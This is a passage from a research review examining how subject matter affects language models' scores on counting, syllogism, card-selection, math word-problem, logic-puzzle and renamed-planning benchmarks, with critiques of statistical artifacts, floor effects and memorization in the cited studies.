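Overall accuracy stayed between 20% and 22%, but accuracy in individual categories varied more. On phone lists, it rose from 20% for the original model to 30% for a version trained on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences. The researchers described such shifts as unpredictable and hard to control.

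Most of the shifts could easily be noise. A rise from 20% to 30% is eight more correct lists out of 80, or about one and a half standard errors. The version trained on the same conversations by the other method scored 23%, and the researchers treated that seven-point difference as unimportant. The evidence of a real shift is stronger for addresses, where accuracy fell from 16% to between 9% and 12% in all six versions. But all six comparisons use the same original score, which may have been a few lists too high by chance.

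The researchers also noted that the same versions changed by at most 2.4 points on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark. But GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so its scores vary by chance only about a third as much as a category score based on 80 lists.

The paper's last experiment tested o3, Claude and Kimi on a more practical task. Each model acted as an agent that had to submit a batch of entries, along with the number of entries, to a simulated service. It could run Python code and make up to five tool calls. Accuracy was higher than in ordinary counting, but the semantic gap was also larger.

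Python counts chemicals and cities equally well, but the model has to write out the whole list twice, first to get it into Python and then for the submission. For 600 chemicals, each copy takes about 25,000 tokens, which again exceeds Kimi's output limit if the same settings applied.

Copying can fail even without long names. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked two newer models to copy a sequence of identical letters into a tool call. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied perfectly up to 420 letters and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer sequences, Gemini dropped blocks of 50 to 200 letters and Claude duplicated material. Keeping one's place is easier when the entries differ, so the limit for a list of chemicals could be higher. Still, the agents' gap may come from copying rather than counting. A developer could avoid copying errors by giving the program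 a reference to the stored list, so the model never has to retype it.

### Why stronger models had larger gaps

In WhatCounts, models with higher average accuracy had larger gaps. Ríos-García and colleagues found this surprising and interpreted it as a sign that better models are more fragile. A floor effect is a simpler explanation for part of the pattern, since a model that fails nearly everything cannot have a large gap.

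Suppose that switching from lists of cities to lists of chemicals lowers every model's log-odds of a correct answer by 2. A mid-level model might get 73% of the city lists right and 27% of the chemical lists, a gap of 46 percentage points. A weak model might go from 4.7% to 0.7%, a gap of 4 points, and a very strong model from 99.3% to 95.3%, also a gap of 4 points. The gap in percentage points would first rise and then fall as models improved, even though the effect on the log-odds was the same for all of them.

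The design of WhatCounts makes a floor effect likely. Each length range has 20 lists, so a model that can count only the lists in one range can't have a gap above 25 points between categories. Dai and Fan tested many models to find how many identical letters each could count before it was wrong more often than right. The limit was 30 for DeepSeek-V3, 72 for Kimi K2, 103 for o3 and 382 for Claude Sonnet 4 without extended reasoning. If these limits also apply to WhatCounts, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would fail nearly all lists of 85 or more entries in every category.

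The floor doesn't explain why o3's gap is much larger than Claude's, since neither limit is especially low. A fairer comparison would test each model at lengths where it gets about half the lists right. Until someone does that, a larger gap in percentage points isn't good evidence of greater fragility.

### Meaning or form?

The gaps for o3 and probably Claude are real, but the six categories differ in much more than meaning. Simple reading mistakes could produce a large gap. Suppose a model follows a correct counting procedure but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its place at each token. Ten cities take about 33 tokens and ten chemicals about 412, so the model would get 97% of the city lists right and 66% of the chemical lists. The difference in token length alone would cause this 31-point gap.

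Length can't fully explain how hard items are to count. Ríos-García and colleagues found that symbols could be hard even though they average fewer than 3 tokens, while models counted phone numbers well at an average of more than 7. But symbols are also unusual characters, and chemical names are full of punctuation. When the researchers compared pipes, commas and semicolons as separators, the choice made a notable difference only for chemicals, presumably because their names contain commas.

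Six categories aren't enough to separate the effects of length, punctuation, familiarity and meaning. A better-controlled experiment would use the same invented words twice, once as names of towns and once as names of chemicals, so that only one noun in the question changed.

Akhbari, Gawali and Dronen (2024), in *SetLexSem Challenge*, came closer to isolating the effect of meaning, although they tested set operations instead of counting. They asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to combine or compare two sets of words. In one condition, each set came from a single group, such as mammals or vehicles. In another, they swapped half the members, so that both sets mixed mammals with vehicles.

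Accuracy was 91.8% when the groups were separate and 71.9% after the swap. With words drawn at random from the same vocabulary, it was 81.1%, so related words raised accuracy when the groups were separate and lowered it after the swap. The swap keeps the same words, so their length, frequency and punctuation can't explain the 20-point drop.

Most of the drop in accuracy was in intersection, the task of listing the words that two sets share. Accuracy on this task fell from 91.1% to 50.1%, while accuracy at combining the sets fell only from 91.6% to 88.6%. In one published example, one set contains "appearing" and "grandpa" and the other contains "appearance" and "gramps". No word is in both sets, so the intersection is empty, but a model could easily mistake near-synonyms for matches. Some of these pairs are also spelled alike, which may contribute to the errors.

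This is fairly good evidence that relationships of meaning can interfere with a simple formal task. It applies less well to WhatCounts, where each list contains only one kind of thing and the task doesn't require matching.

Akhbari and colleagues also found that greater length can lower or raise accuracy, depending on what is being counted. Claude Haiku's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 73.2% as the numbers in the sets grew from one digit to four, but rose from 86.0% to 95.3% as words grew from one letter to four. A single statistical correction for length would therefore be wrong for at least one of these categories.

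### Counting with no subject matter

Dai and Fan tested counting without any subject matter. In their basic test, they give a model a row of identical letters ("a, a, a") and ask how many there are. They start with one letter, add one at a time, and estimate the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. They call this length the counting capacity. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 letters and the highest was 627.

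Changing the symbol could greatly change a model's counting capacity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a capacity of 370 with the Latin letter "a", 96 with the Greek letter alpha and 53 with a Chinese character. When a section sign (§) replaced the comma between the letters, its capacity fell to 42. Repeated measurements of one model can differ by 20 to 30%, but these differences are much larger. The number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of the variation within models.

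A list of the word "alpha" repeated has no more subject matter than a list of the letter "a" repeated, so spelling and punctuation alone can make a model count several times further. If a model counts cities and chemicals to different lengths, the difference doesn't have to come from what the words mean.

Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of symbol and separator to see how general these effects are. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between combinations for 6%. The remaining 18% came from chance and from particular models doing poorly on particular combinations. The models ranked in mostly the same order on every combination. But among six open-weight models of more similar ability, differences between models accounted for 39% of the variation and differences between combinations for 30%. So the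 choice of symbol matters most when comparing models of similar ability.

Reasoning didn't help the typical model here either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although the median model generated 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They argue that a model can't keep its place among identical letters because a note such as "50 so far" doesn't identify a position in the row. The entries in WhatCounts are all different, so a model could number them as it goes, and it is unclear why more reasoning didn't help o3 there.

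Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms, and that the approximation depends on the meaning of the input. A counting program gives the same answer for alphas as for a's, so the sensitivity to symbols in these results supports the idea that models aren't running such a program, but it doesn't support the claim about meaning.

The scores don't establish even the more modest idea. A person counting by hand will probably make more mistakes with 600 chemical names than with 600 short town names, but is still counting. Errors that vary with the input could come from a crude approximation or from a sound procedure that sometimes misreads or skips an entry. Total accuracy isn't enough to tell which, but the pattern of errors and the model's internal workings might be.

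In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan concluded that all models lack open-ended logical generalization. In the revised version, they are more cautious. They present counting as a possible measure of how well models keep track of long tasks, and call its wider importance a hypothesis.

The WhatCounts results also come from models that newer ones have replaced. Dai and Fan's tests include several models from 2026, with capacities of 317 for Claude Fable 5, 352 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about 95 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models aren't always better at this, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 620 and the later Claude Opus 5 only 179. All of these models still miscount eventually, so they could show a semantic gap, but a test made of repeated letters can't measure one. Ríos-García and colleagues have published their code, so anyone with access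 to a current model could test it on the six categories, preferably with several hundred lists in each.

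## Controlled experiments on logical reasoning

Unlike the subject of a list in a counting test, the subject matter of a logic question can hint at the answer, because it may make the conclusion look right or wrong before anyone has checked the reasoning. Experimenters can therefore choose content that suggests either the correct answer or a wrong one. They can do this with almost the same words, which removes most of the differences in length and spelling that complicate the counting results.

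### Validity and believability

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are true. Validity is separate from whether the conclusion is believable, which depends on what the reader knows about the world. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) give an example of each combination of validity and believability in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*.

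| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

The two valid arguments have the same form, and so do the two invalid ones. Roses are flowers, but the argument doesn't prove it, since the same reasoning would also lead to the conclusion that mice are insects.

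Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Logic and belief lead to the same answer on the robin and mouse items, and to different answers on the whale and rose items. Researchers often measure belief bias as accuracy on the first kind of item minus accuracy on the second. Suppose a test has the same number of items for each of the four combinations of validity and believability. Someone who went only by belief would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, which is a bias of 100 points and an overall score of 50%, the same as guessing. Someone who called every argument valid would also score 50% overall but would have a belief bias of zero.

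A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, such as "all mammals walk" in the argument about whales. The design therefore can't rule out that a low score on these arguments comes from rejecting the premise rather than the conclusion.

### Belief bias and the card task in people

In 1983, Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge syllogisms of these four kinds. According to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), the participants accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker.

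The other classic experiment is Peter Wason's card task from the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. Most people choose the D, but many then choose the 3, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* that fewer than 10% of people pick the correct pair in abstract versions like this one. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians scored below 50% in one study.

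Far more people choose the right cards when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The logical form is the same, but the rule is now familiar, has an obvious purpose, and states what people must do instead of describing a pattern. The improvement alone can't show which of these differences matters.

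### Three tasks for people and language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave logical reasoning problems to language models. They first posted their results in 2022 and published a revised version in 2024, for which they also tested nearly a thousand people. They wrote new problems because the models could have read the classic ones during training. Each task also had a version with nonsense words, about which nobody should have any beliefs.

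The five models in the revised version included GPT-3.5 and several from Google. None wrote out any reasoning. The researchers gave each model a fixed set of answers and counted as its choice the one whose probability rose most when the question was included. In the easiest task, they used the most probable answer instead.

The easiest task was a single inference about a comparison. For example, if seas are bigger than puddles, are puddles smaller or bigger than seas? In the version that conflicts with common knowledge, the premise is that seas are smaller than puddles, so the correct answer is that puddles are bigger. The content had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, in people or in any of the models. Nearly all of them had almost perfect accuracy, which left little room for an effect. But the content still influenced the models, which were less confident when the correct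 answer contradicted common knowledge.

For the syllogisms, the researchers wrote 12 sets of four arguments, one for each combination of validity and believability. The arguments in a set used the same three groups of things, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, so unfamiliar or long words can't explain differences in accuracy within a set. People and all five models were significantly more accurate when the argument was valid and believable or invalid and unbelievable. As in the 1983 experiment, the largest part of the effect was a tendency to accept believable conclusions.

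The nonsense syllogisms were not a fully neutral comparison, because GPT-3.5 and one other model tended to call all of them valid. A model that does this scores 50% if half the arguments are valid, but that score reflects only its default answer.

Participants in the card task had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. Overall, they did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on realistic rules but not on arbitrary ones. Participants and three of the models did significantly better with realistic rules, and the advantage was borderline significant for the other two models.

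An arbitrary rule can be harder for reasons other than its lack of meaning. One arbitrary rule required a Fibonacci number on any card with a verb, so a model had to know that 13 is a Fibonacci number and 4 isn't. Lampinen and colleagues tested these classifications separately and found them about equally difficult for realistic and arbitrary rules. Their statistical analysis also included a random effect for items, which avoids the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy of generalizing beyond the tested items without accounting for variation between them. With 12 rules of each kind, though, the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

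*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility (2025)*, a study of models' internal representations, cites several later experiments with similar results.

### Propositional logic and negation

Propositional logic deals with arguments that join whole statements with words such as "if", "or" and "not". *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, on 1,800 newly generated questions about such arguments, combined with five existing datasets. On valid arguments, average accuracy was 72% when the content agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it conflicted.

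The gap depended heavily on the form of the argument. It was small for the simplest form, "if A then B; A; so B". It exceeded 30 points for "A or B; not A; so B", which is hardly longer but contains a negation. Adding more steps to an argument did not widen the gap. This suggests that benchmark designers who want to reveal content effects should add negations rather than steps.

Joishy and colleagues also halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7, by first asking the model whether a statement was believable and then asking the logic question in a separate turn. Asking both questions in a single prompt did not reduce the gap. They think the first question helps models disregard believability when answering the second. It might also just make clear that believability and validity are different, in which case some of the original gap came from misunderstanding the task. Stating the difference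 in the instructions, without asking about believability, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Obligations and permissions

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, includes the rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested 11 inference patterns of this kind with different content. GPT-4o scored 94.0% when the content agreed with common sense, 72.3% when it contradicted common sense (for example, by stating that caring for one's children is not obligatory) and 87.3% when it made no sense.

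Part of the 22-point gap may come from a difference in structure between the two sets of items. Judging from the percentages, there were 200 commonsense items and 220 contradictory ones. Each pattern had 20 items of each kind, so one pattern apparently had no commonsense version. Even if GPT-4o failed all 20 extra items, the gap on the rest would be 14.5 points, so content probably still matters.

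Ozeki and colleagues report the opposite result for Phi-4, a smaller model, with 88.0% on contradictory items and 75.9% on commonsense ones. These two numbers are almost certainly in the wrong columns. There were 220 contradictory items and 200 commonsense ones. No whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives 88.0%, but 176 out of 200 does, and 167 out of 220 gives 75.9%. Swapping the two numbers also reproduces Phi-4's overall score of 82.5%. Phi-4 therefore seems to have had an ordinary content effect, scoring about 12 points higher on commonsense items.

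GPT-4o's gap was only 4.4 points on the same study's syllogisms about obligations, or about one standard error with 160 items of each kind. Nonsense items were harder than either kind. The size of a content effect on one kind of logic problem is therefore a poor guide to its size on another.

Abe and colleagues tested newer models on the card task, including some that reason at length before answering. They compared rules about obligations, such as a nurse having to wear gloves if blood is spilled, with arbitrary rules, such as one linking prime numbers to lowercase letters. Each type had 80 problems, made from 20 rules by adding "not" to the first half, the second half, both or neither. To get a problem right, a model had to name exactly the right cards. All nine models did better on the obligation rules. The table shows the scores of the four reasoning models when the prompt included no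 example questions.

| Model | Obligations | Arbitrary rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% | 30.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.8% | 60.0% | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% | 45.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40.0% | 27.5 |

Ambiguous questions may account for much of these large gaps. The published prompt doesn't specify what can be on the back of a card. One arbitrary rule is that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word for a feeling. The answer key requires turning over the percent sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also chose "Fast", which counted as an error. But "Fast" isn't a musical note either, so the rule, taken literally, also applies to that card, and its other side needs checking.

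A similar problem affects rules without negation. If multiples of 3 must have a musical instrument on the opposite side, a card showing 11 might have a 9 on its back, which would break the rule. In two groups of problems, this literal reading requires exactly one extra card, and choosing that card accounted for 17 of gpt-oss-120b's 24 errors on the arbitrary rules. Counting those 17 answers as correct would raise its score to 91% and cut the gap from 30 points to about 9. The obligation rules mostly avoid this problem, because a card that says "gloves" clearly describes what a nurse is wearing. Telling the models that every card has a number on one side and a word on the other would rule out the literal reading.

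Some errors also came from matching bias, a tendency to choose cards that repeat words from the rule, even when a "not" makes them the wrong choice. On rules about obligations, gpt-oss-20b wrongly chose the card that satisfied the second half of the rule 52.5% of the time when the card matched the rule's words, but only 7.5% of the time when it didn't. This shortcut doesn't depend on beliefs about the world, so a test of content effects has to balance it across conditions.

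### Syllogisms in other languages

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested six open-weight models on syllogisms in ten languages. They scored each result by multiplying accuracy by one minus the belief bias. Without intervention, the models averaged 58 out of 100 in English, 48 in six other widely used languages (such as French and Chinese) and 52 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

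The models probably didn't reason better in Telugu than in French. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy and no belief bias, so it scores 50 on this measure. A model that can't interpret an argument can't be biased by its content, so low belief bias is a good sign only if accuracy is well above chance.

SemEval, a series of shared tests for language software, ran a 2026 competition on syllogisms in 12 languages that rewarded high accuracy and small content effects. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small classifier on artificial syllogisms and reached 100% accuracy with no measured bias in three of the four parts, including the plain multilingual one. On the fourth part, which added irrelevant premises in several languages, its accuracy was 89% and its bias was 2.9 points. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also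 earned a perfect score, with software that translates each argument into a code for its form and looks the code up in a table of the 24 valid ones. A system can therefore show no content effects on syllogisms without being able to reason about anything else.

### When accuracy is near its ceiling

The better general-purpose models now also get almost all plain syllogisms right. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-20b, scored at least 99%, with a belief bias below 2 points. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

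Weaker models in the same study had a belief bias of up to 47 points, but most of that figure is probably an artifact. Half of the items used nonsense words, and the researchers counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 18 items were valid and believable, 58 valid and unbelievable, 20 invalid and believable, and 64 invalid and unbelievable. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 78% where logic and belief agree (64 of 82) and 26% where they disagree (20 of 78), an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

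Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the 47-point bias, behaved much like that program. It recognized only 16% of the valid arguments and rejected nearly all the invalid ones. Those two rates alone, with no influence from belief, would produce a gap of about 43 points. Gemma 3 27B erred in the opposite direction, accepting too many arguments, which explains its negative bias of −13.7 points. Poddar and colleagues conclude that models that reason better rely less on content, but this comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion.

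The near-perfect scores don't have this problem, but they leave little room for a difference between the two kinds of item. If a model gets 99.5% right overall and the two kinds are equally common, their scores can't differ by more than one point. Such a result shows that the model can judge plain syllogisms, but is little evidence of whether belief would sway the model on harder problems.

As with counting, the same change in log-odds changes accuracy much less near 100% than near 50%, so detecting it takes far more items. If the log-odds of a correct answer are 1 higher when belief helps than when it hurts, a model near 50% would score about 62% when belief helps and 38% when it hurts. Sixty items of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. For a model whose accuracy falls only from 99.5% to 98.7%, the same chance of detection would take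 about 2,000 items of each kind.

In practice, evaluators can use harder items for strong models and easier ones for models that are guessing. The added difficulty should come from the form of the argument, such as negations or irrelevant premises, rather than from obscure vocabulary. When harder items aren't available, evaluators with access to a model's probabilities can examine its confidence, as Lampinen and colleagues did on their easiest task.

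### Should a test demand more than people can do?

Lampinen and colleagues use the human results to argue that language models can be reasoning even if their accuracy depends on what a problem is about, contrary to what some researchers had claimed. People's accuracy depends on it too, and few would deny that people can reason. On this view, abstract reasoning is a matter of degree in both people and models, and a benchmark should not treat complete independence from content as the minimum for reasoning. Sensitivity to content may even be useful, since most arguments in ordinary life concern familiar things and have believable conclusions.

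Most people are also swayed by whether a conclusion is believable. This is a good reply to the claim that models can't reason, but it does not make a logic benchmark valid. If a test's designers present it as a measure of formal logic, scores that change with the believability of the conclusions contain construct-irrelevant variance, whether people or models take the test. A university wouldn't accept a logic exam on which students lost marks for having accurate beliefs about whales, even if most people made the same mistake.

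As with counting, the right standard depends on how the score will be used. A belief bias as large as that of humans would be a success in a model meant to imitate human judgment, but a serious fault in one that checks whether a conclusion follows from the terms of an unusual contract.

The comparison between people and models has also become dated. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, online volunteers received £2.50 for a session of about ten minutes, and the models answered without reasoning first. Both groups might have done better under other conditions. Several models now judge plain syllogisms almost perfectly whether or not the conclusions are believable, so it is now realistic to expect that much independence from content.

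## New subject matter in established mathematics, puzzle and planning tests

Researchers can also look for content effects in existing tests by changing the subject of a well-known question while keeping its structure. The results are directly relevant to scores that people quote. But the original questions are often in the models' training data, sometimes with the answers, so a lower score on the new version may only mean that the old score was too high.

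### Refilling a word problem

A grade-school problem might read: "Maya buys 4 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each box. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer is 4 × 12 − 9, or 39. To turn the problem into a template, a researcher replaces the name, objects and three numbers with blanks, and stores the answer as a formula, x × y − z. A program can then fill in the blanks and calculate the answer to every new version.

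The smallest change is to replace the name Maya with Tomasz. A larger one moves the problem to a farm, where a driver loads 4 crates of 12 melons and 9 melons fall off the truck. The calculation is still 4 × 12 − 9, so this is a content substitution.

Changing the facts used in the calculation changes more than the subject matter. If Maya buys 37 boxes of 148 pencils and gives away 89, the steps are the same but the arithmetic is harder. The item is no longer a clean test of content, because a wrong answer may be a slip in multiplication. If she buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 from each box, the operations change and the item becomes a new problem, with the answer 4 × (12 − 9), or 12.

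Długosz and colleagues measure the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms. The total is about 2.6 for Maya's original problem and 5.7 for the version with 37 boxes.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues used templates of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), but its main dataset changes names and numbers together, so scores on it can't isolate the effect of new names. Długosz and colleagues retested the eight models whose scores had changed significantly in their reanalysis, using four other prompts with reworded sample solutions or solutions written as Python code. For five of the eight, the change was not significant with any of these prompts, so the original result may depend partly on the form of the prompt.

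The paper's largest effect came from a separate test, which added an irrelevant statement to each question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged whether each added statement was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected statement was that the goods had cost €12 each in last month's sale, which could leave a reader unsure which price to use.

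The drop was about as large as in 2024 on all 945 questions, but between 0 and 2 points on the 117 approved ones. A sample of 117 is too small to rule out a small effect, and GPT-5.5 may have rejected some statements that were irrelevant but tempting. Still, most of the original drop probably came from questions that had become unclear.

### GSM-SEM

Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, changed the story of each problem more thoroughly while trying to keep its numbers, calculation and answer. They prompted a language model to write variants in two ways. In the first, they gave it the worked solution and asked for a question that fits it. In the second, they gave it the original question and asked for new facts around the same numbers, so a spreading plague might become a spreading rumor.

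Software then checks that the numbers match, and GPT-4o judges whether the original answer still looks correct. The software also discards variants that are too similar to the original or to each other. Singh and colleagues generated 1,000 variants from 100 GSM8K questions, and 685 passed these steps and a human review. They applied the same method to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, an earlier set with added distractions and changed numbers or operations.

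The 12 models tested include o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each ran at two levels of reasoning, so there are 14 sets of results. The table shows the average drop in score from the original GSM8K questions, with the number of variants in parentheses.

| Filter | New stories for GSM8K | For GSM-Symbolic | For GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 points (685) | 4.0 (2,525) | 5.0 (1,436) |
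| Medium | 4.0 (300) | 8.3 (1,150) | 13.5 (637) |
| Strictest | 12.0 (111) | 26.2 (391) | 27.7 (279) |

The drop of about 28% reported in the abstract comes from the strictest filter, which removes every variant that three other models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) all solved. The medium filter removes some of these variants, depending on how similar they are to the original.

Filtering of this kind lowers scores even if content has no effect. Suppose 85% of a test's questions are easy, and models get 99% of those and 75% of the others right. Removing the easy questions lowers their overall score from 95.4% to 75%, even though the remaining questions are unchanged. The original questions didn't have to pass the same filter, so the larger drops are poor evidence about the effect of content.

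The unfiltered drop of 2.3 points is more informative, and it was significant in 11 of the 14 sets of results. Plain paraphrases of the same questions lowered scores by 1.2 points on average, so the new stories lowered them by only about one point more than rewording did. Singh and colleagues also report that new stories amplify the effect of other changes. Without the filter, this holds at most for GSM-Symbolic, where new stories increased the drop from 2.4 to 4.0 points. For GSM-Plus, the drop was 5.4 points without new stories and 5.0 with them.

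Some variants change the problem as well as its subject matter. In one published example, a shopper takes $1,100 to a store, buys 4 packs of crackers at 25 cents each, and spends the rest on $1 pretzels except for $11 in change. The answer is 1,088 pretzels. A version that is often harder for models uses baskets of fruit and vegetables, and says that the shopper "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change. Reaching 1,088 now requires calculating the percentage and assuming that she didn't spend the whole $1,100. If she did, the answer would be 1,099.

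Templates have similar faults. Singh and colleagues found GSM-Symbolic questions in which someone catches four or six fish, but the text gives the weights of only three.

Singh and colleagues also tried their method on three other benchmarks, with Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models lost about 5 points on timetable questions from BIG-Bench Hard (2022). On the newer LogicBench, one model lost half a point and the other gained 2.6. On NLR-BIRD, a 2025 test of describing tables in words, both gained about 3 points. The researchers suggest that models had memorized the oldest benchmark, but faulty variants could also explain the drop. In the published timetable example, a restaurant's happy hour and dinner run from 2pm to 10pm, but the answer key has 2pm to 8pm.

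### Three explanations for a drop

When a model scores lower on a valid new version of a test, it may have memorized the original. Alternatively, the familiar content may have helped it work out the answers, or the new version may require an extra skill, such as converting a percentage.

Memorization is sometimes visible in a model's working. One GSM8K question involves a peach drink that is four-sixths water, and its answer is 14 liters. A faulty variant made the drink 60% water, which changes the answer to 13.4 liters. Llama 4 Maverick still multiplied by two-thirds, a fraction that appears nowhere in the variant, and answered 14, so it had almost certainly seen the original question.

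Familiar content could help a model even when it has not memorized the answer. In a planning task, for example, a model may have learned from ordinary language that people hold things after picking them up. Replacing "pick up" with a nonsense word removes that hint, but it also requires the model to keep track of what the nonsense word means. A drop in score could come from either the missing hint or the added work.

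### Logic grid puzzles

A logic grid puzzle gives clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee", and the solver works out who lives in which house with which pet and drink. Solutions to the two best-known examples, the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, are widely available online. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, used these two puzzles to build a benchmark called Mystery-Zebra. They translated each clue into symbols, replaced some of the content, and rewrote the clues in uniform phrasing.

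Some versions replace one to five whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies. Others keep the categories but replace every entry, so that yellow becomes azure. The score is the share of the solution's 25 cells that a model fills in correctly, and guessing gives 20%.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solved the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. Their scores fell to about 20% when all five categories were new, or when the categories stayed the same but the entries were new. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did well with up to two new categories and worse with three or more.

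Memorization is the most likely explanation for the GPT models' results. "Azure" is an ordinary color word, and it's hard to see how "yellow" could make the clues easier to combine. The change also doesn't add a step to the solution. However, the evidence comes from only two puzzles, with three versions of each kind of replacement.

Beyer and Reed also generated 4,250 new puzzles and gave them to open-weight models. Qwen 2.5-72B had done almost as well as the GPT models on the original Einstein puzzle. On new puzzles with five categories of four entries, which are smaller than the famous ones, it filled in 26% of the cells correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Many of the new puzzles have harder clues, so the comparison isn't exact, but a model that had solved the Einstein puzzle by reasoning should have done better.

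### Planning with renamed actions

In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks on a table using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. It can hold one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top. In a renamed version, Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block is called "attack", and a block on top of another "craves" it. The instructions still define what each action does, so conventional planning software solves both versions equally well.

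In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld tasks with meaningless strings in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B produced valid plans for 27 tasks when the names were ordinary, 19 when half were replaced, and 16 when all were replaced. The rules and the shortest plans stayed the same, and the researchers attribute the whole drop to how easily the model can interpret the names. But a plan also failed if it contained a name that wasn't in the instructions, so some of the drop may come from miscopied strings.

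The size of the drop in accuracy depends heavily on which new names are used. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 300 four-block puzzles under 15 sets of names. Its accuracy was 96% with ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the others. It did worst when the new words were related in some other way, as "plant" and "harvest" are, and better when they were an incoherent mixture. This suggests that misleading words lower accuracy further than the loss of helpful words alone. When the names were random strings, QwQ often recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated them back. A study with only one set of new names could have reported almost any drop between 49 and 91 points.

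The scores of stronger models fall much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight planning domains, then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −14 |
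| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −30 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −20 |

The tasks were new, so the models can't have memorized their solutions. GPT-5's drop of 15 percentage points must therefore come from losing familiar names or from the difficulty of handling unfamiliar ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop of less than 4 points may be partly chance, though the model used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks.

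A model could still recognize a famous domain in disguise and use general strategies it had learned for it. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, but never the other four. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the domains were disguised, so recognition doesn't explain why its overall drop was so small.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) rewrote Blocksworld tasks as abstract changes to a graph, a network of points and links. On ordinary tasks, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for more than 100 target blocks. On the graph version, its successful plans were still as short as possible, but it began to fail occasionally at about 90 targets and failed consistently after 150. The researchers point out that the graph format is much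 less common, which could explain why failures began at fewer targets.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

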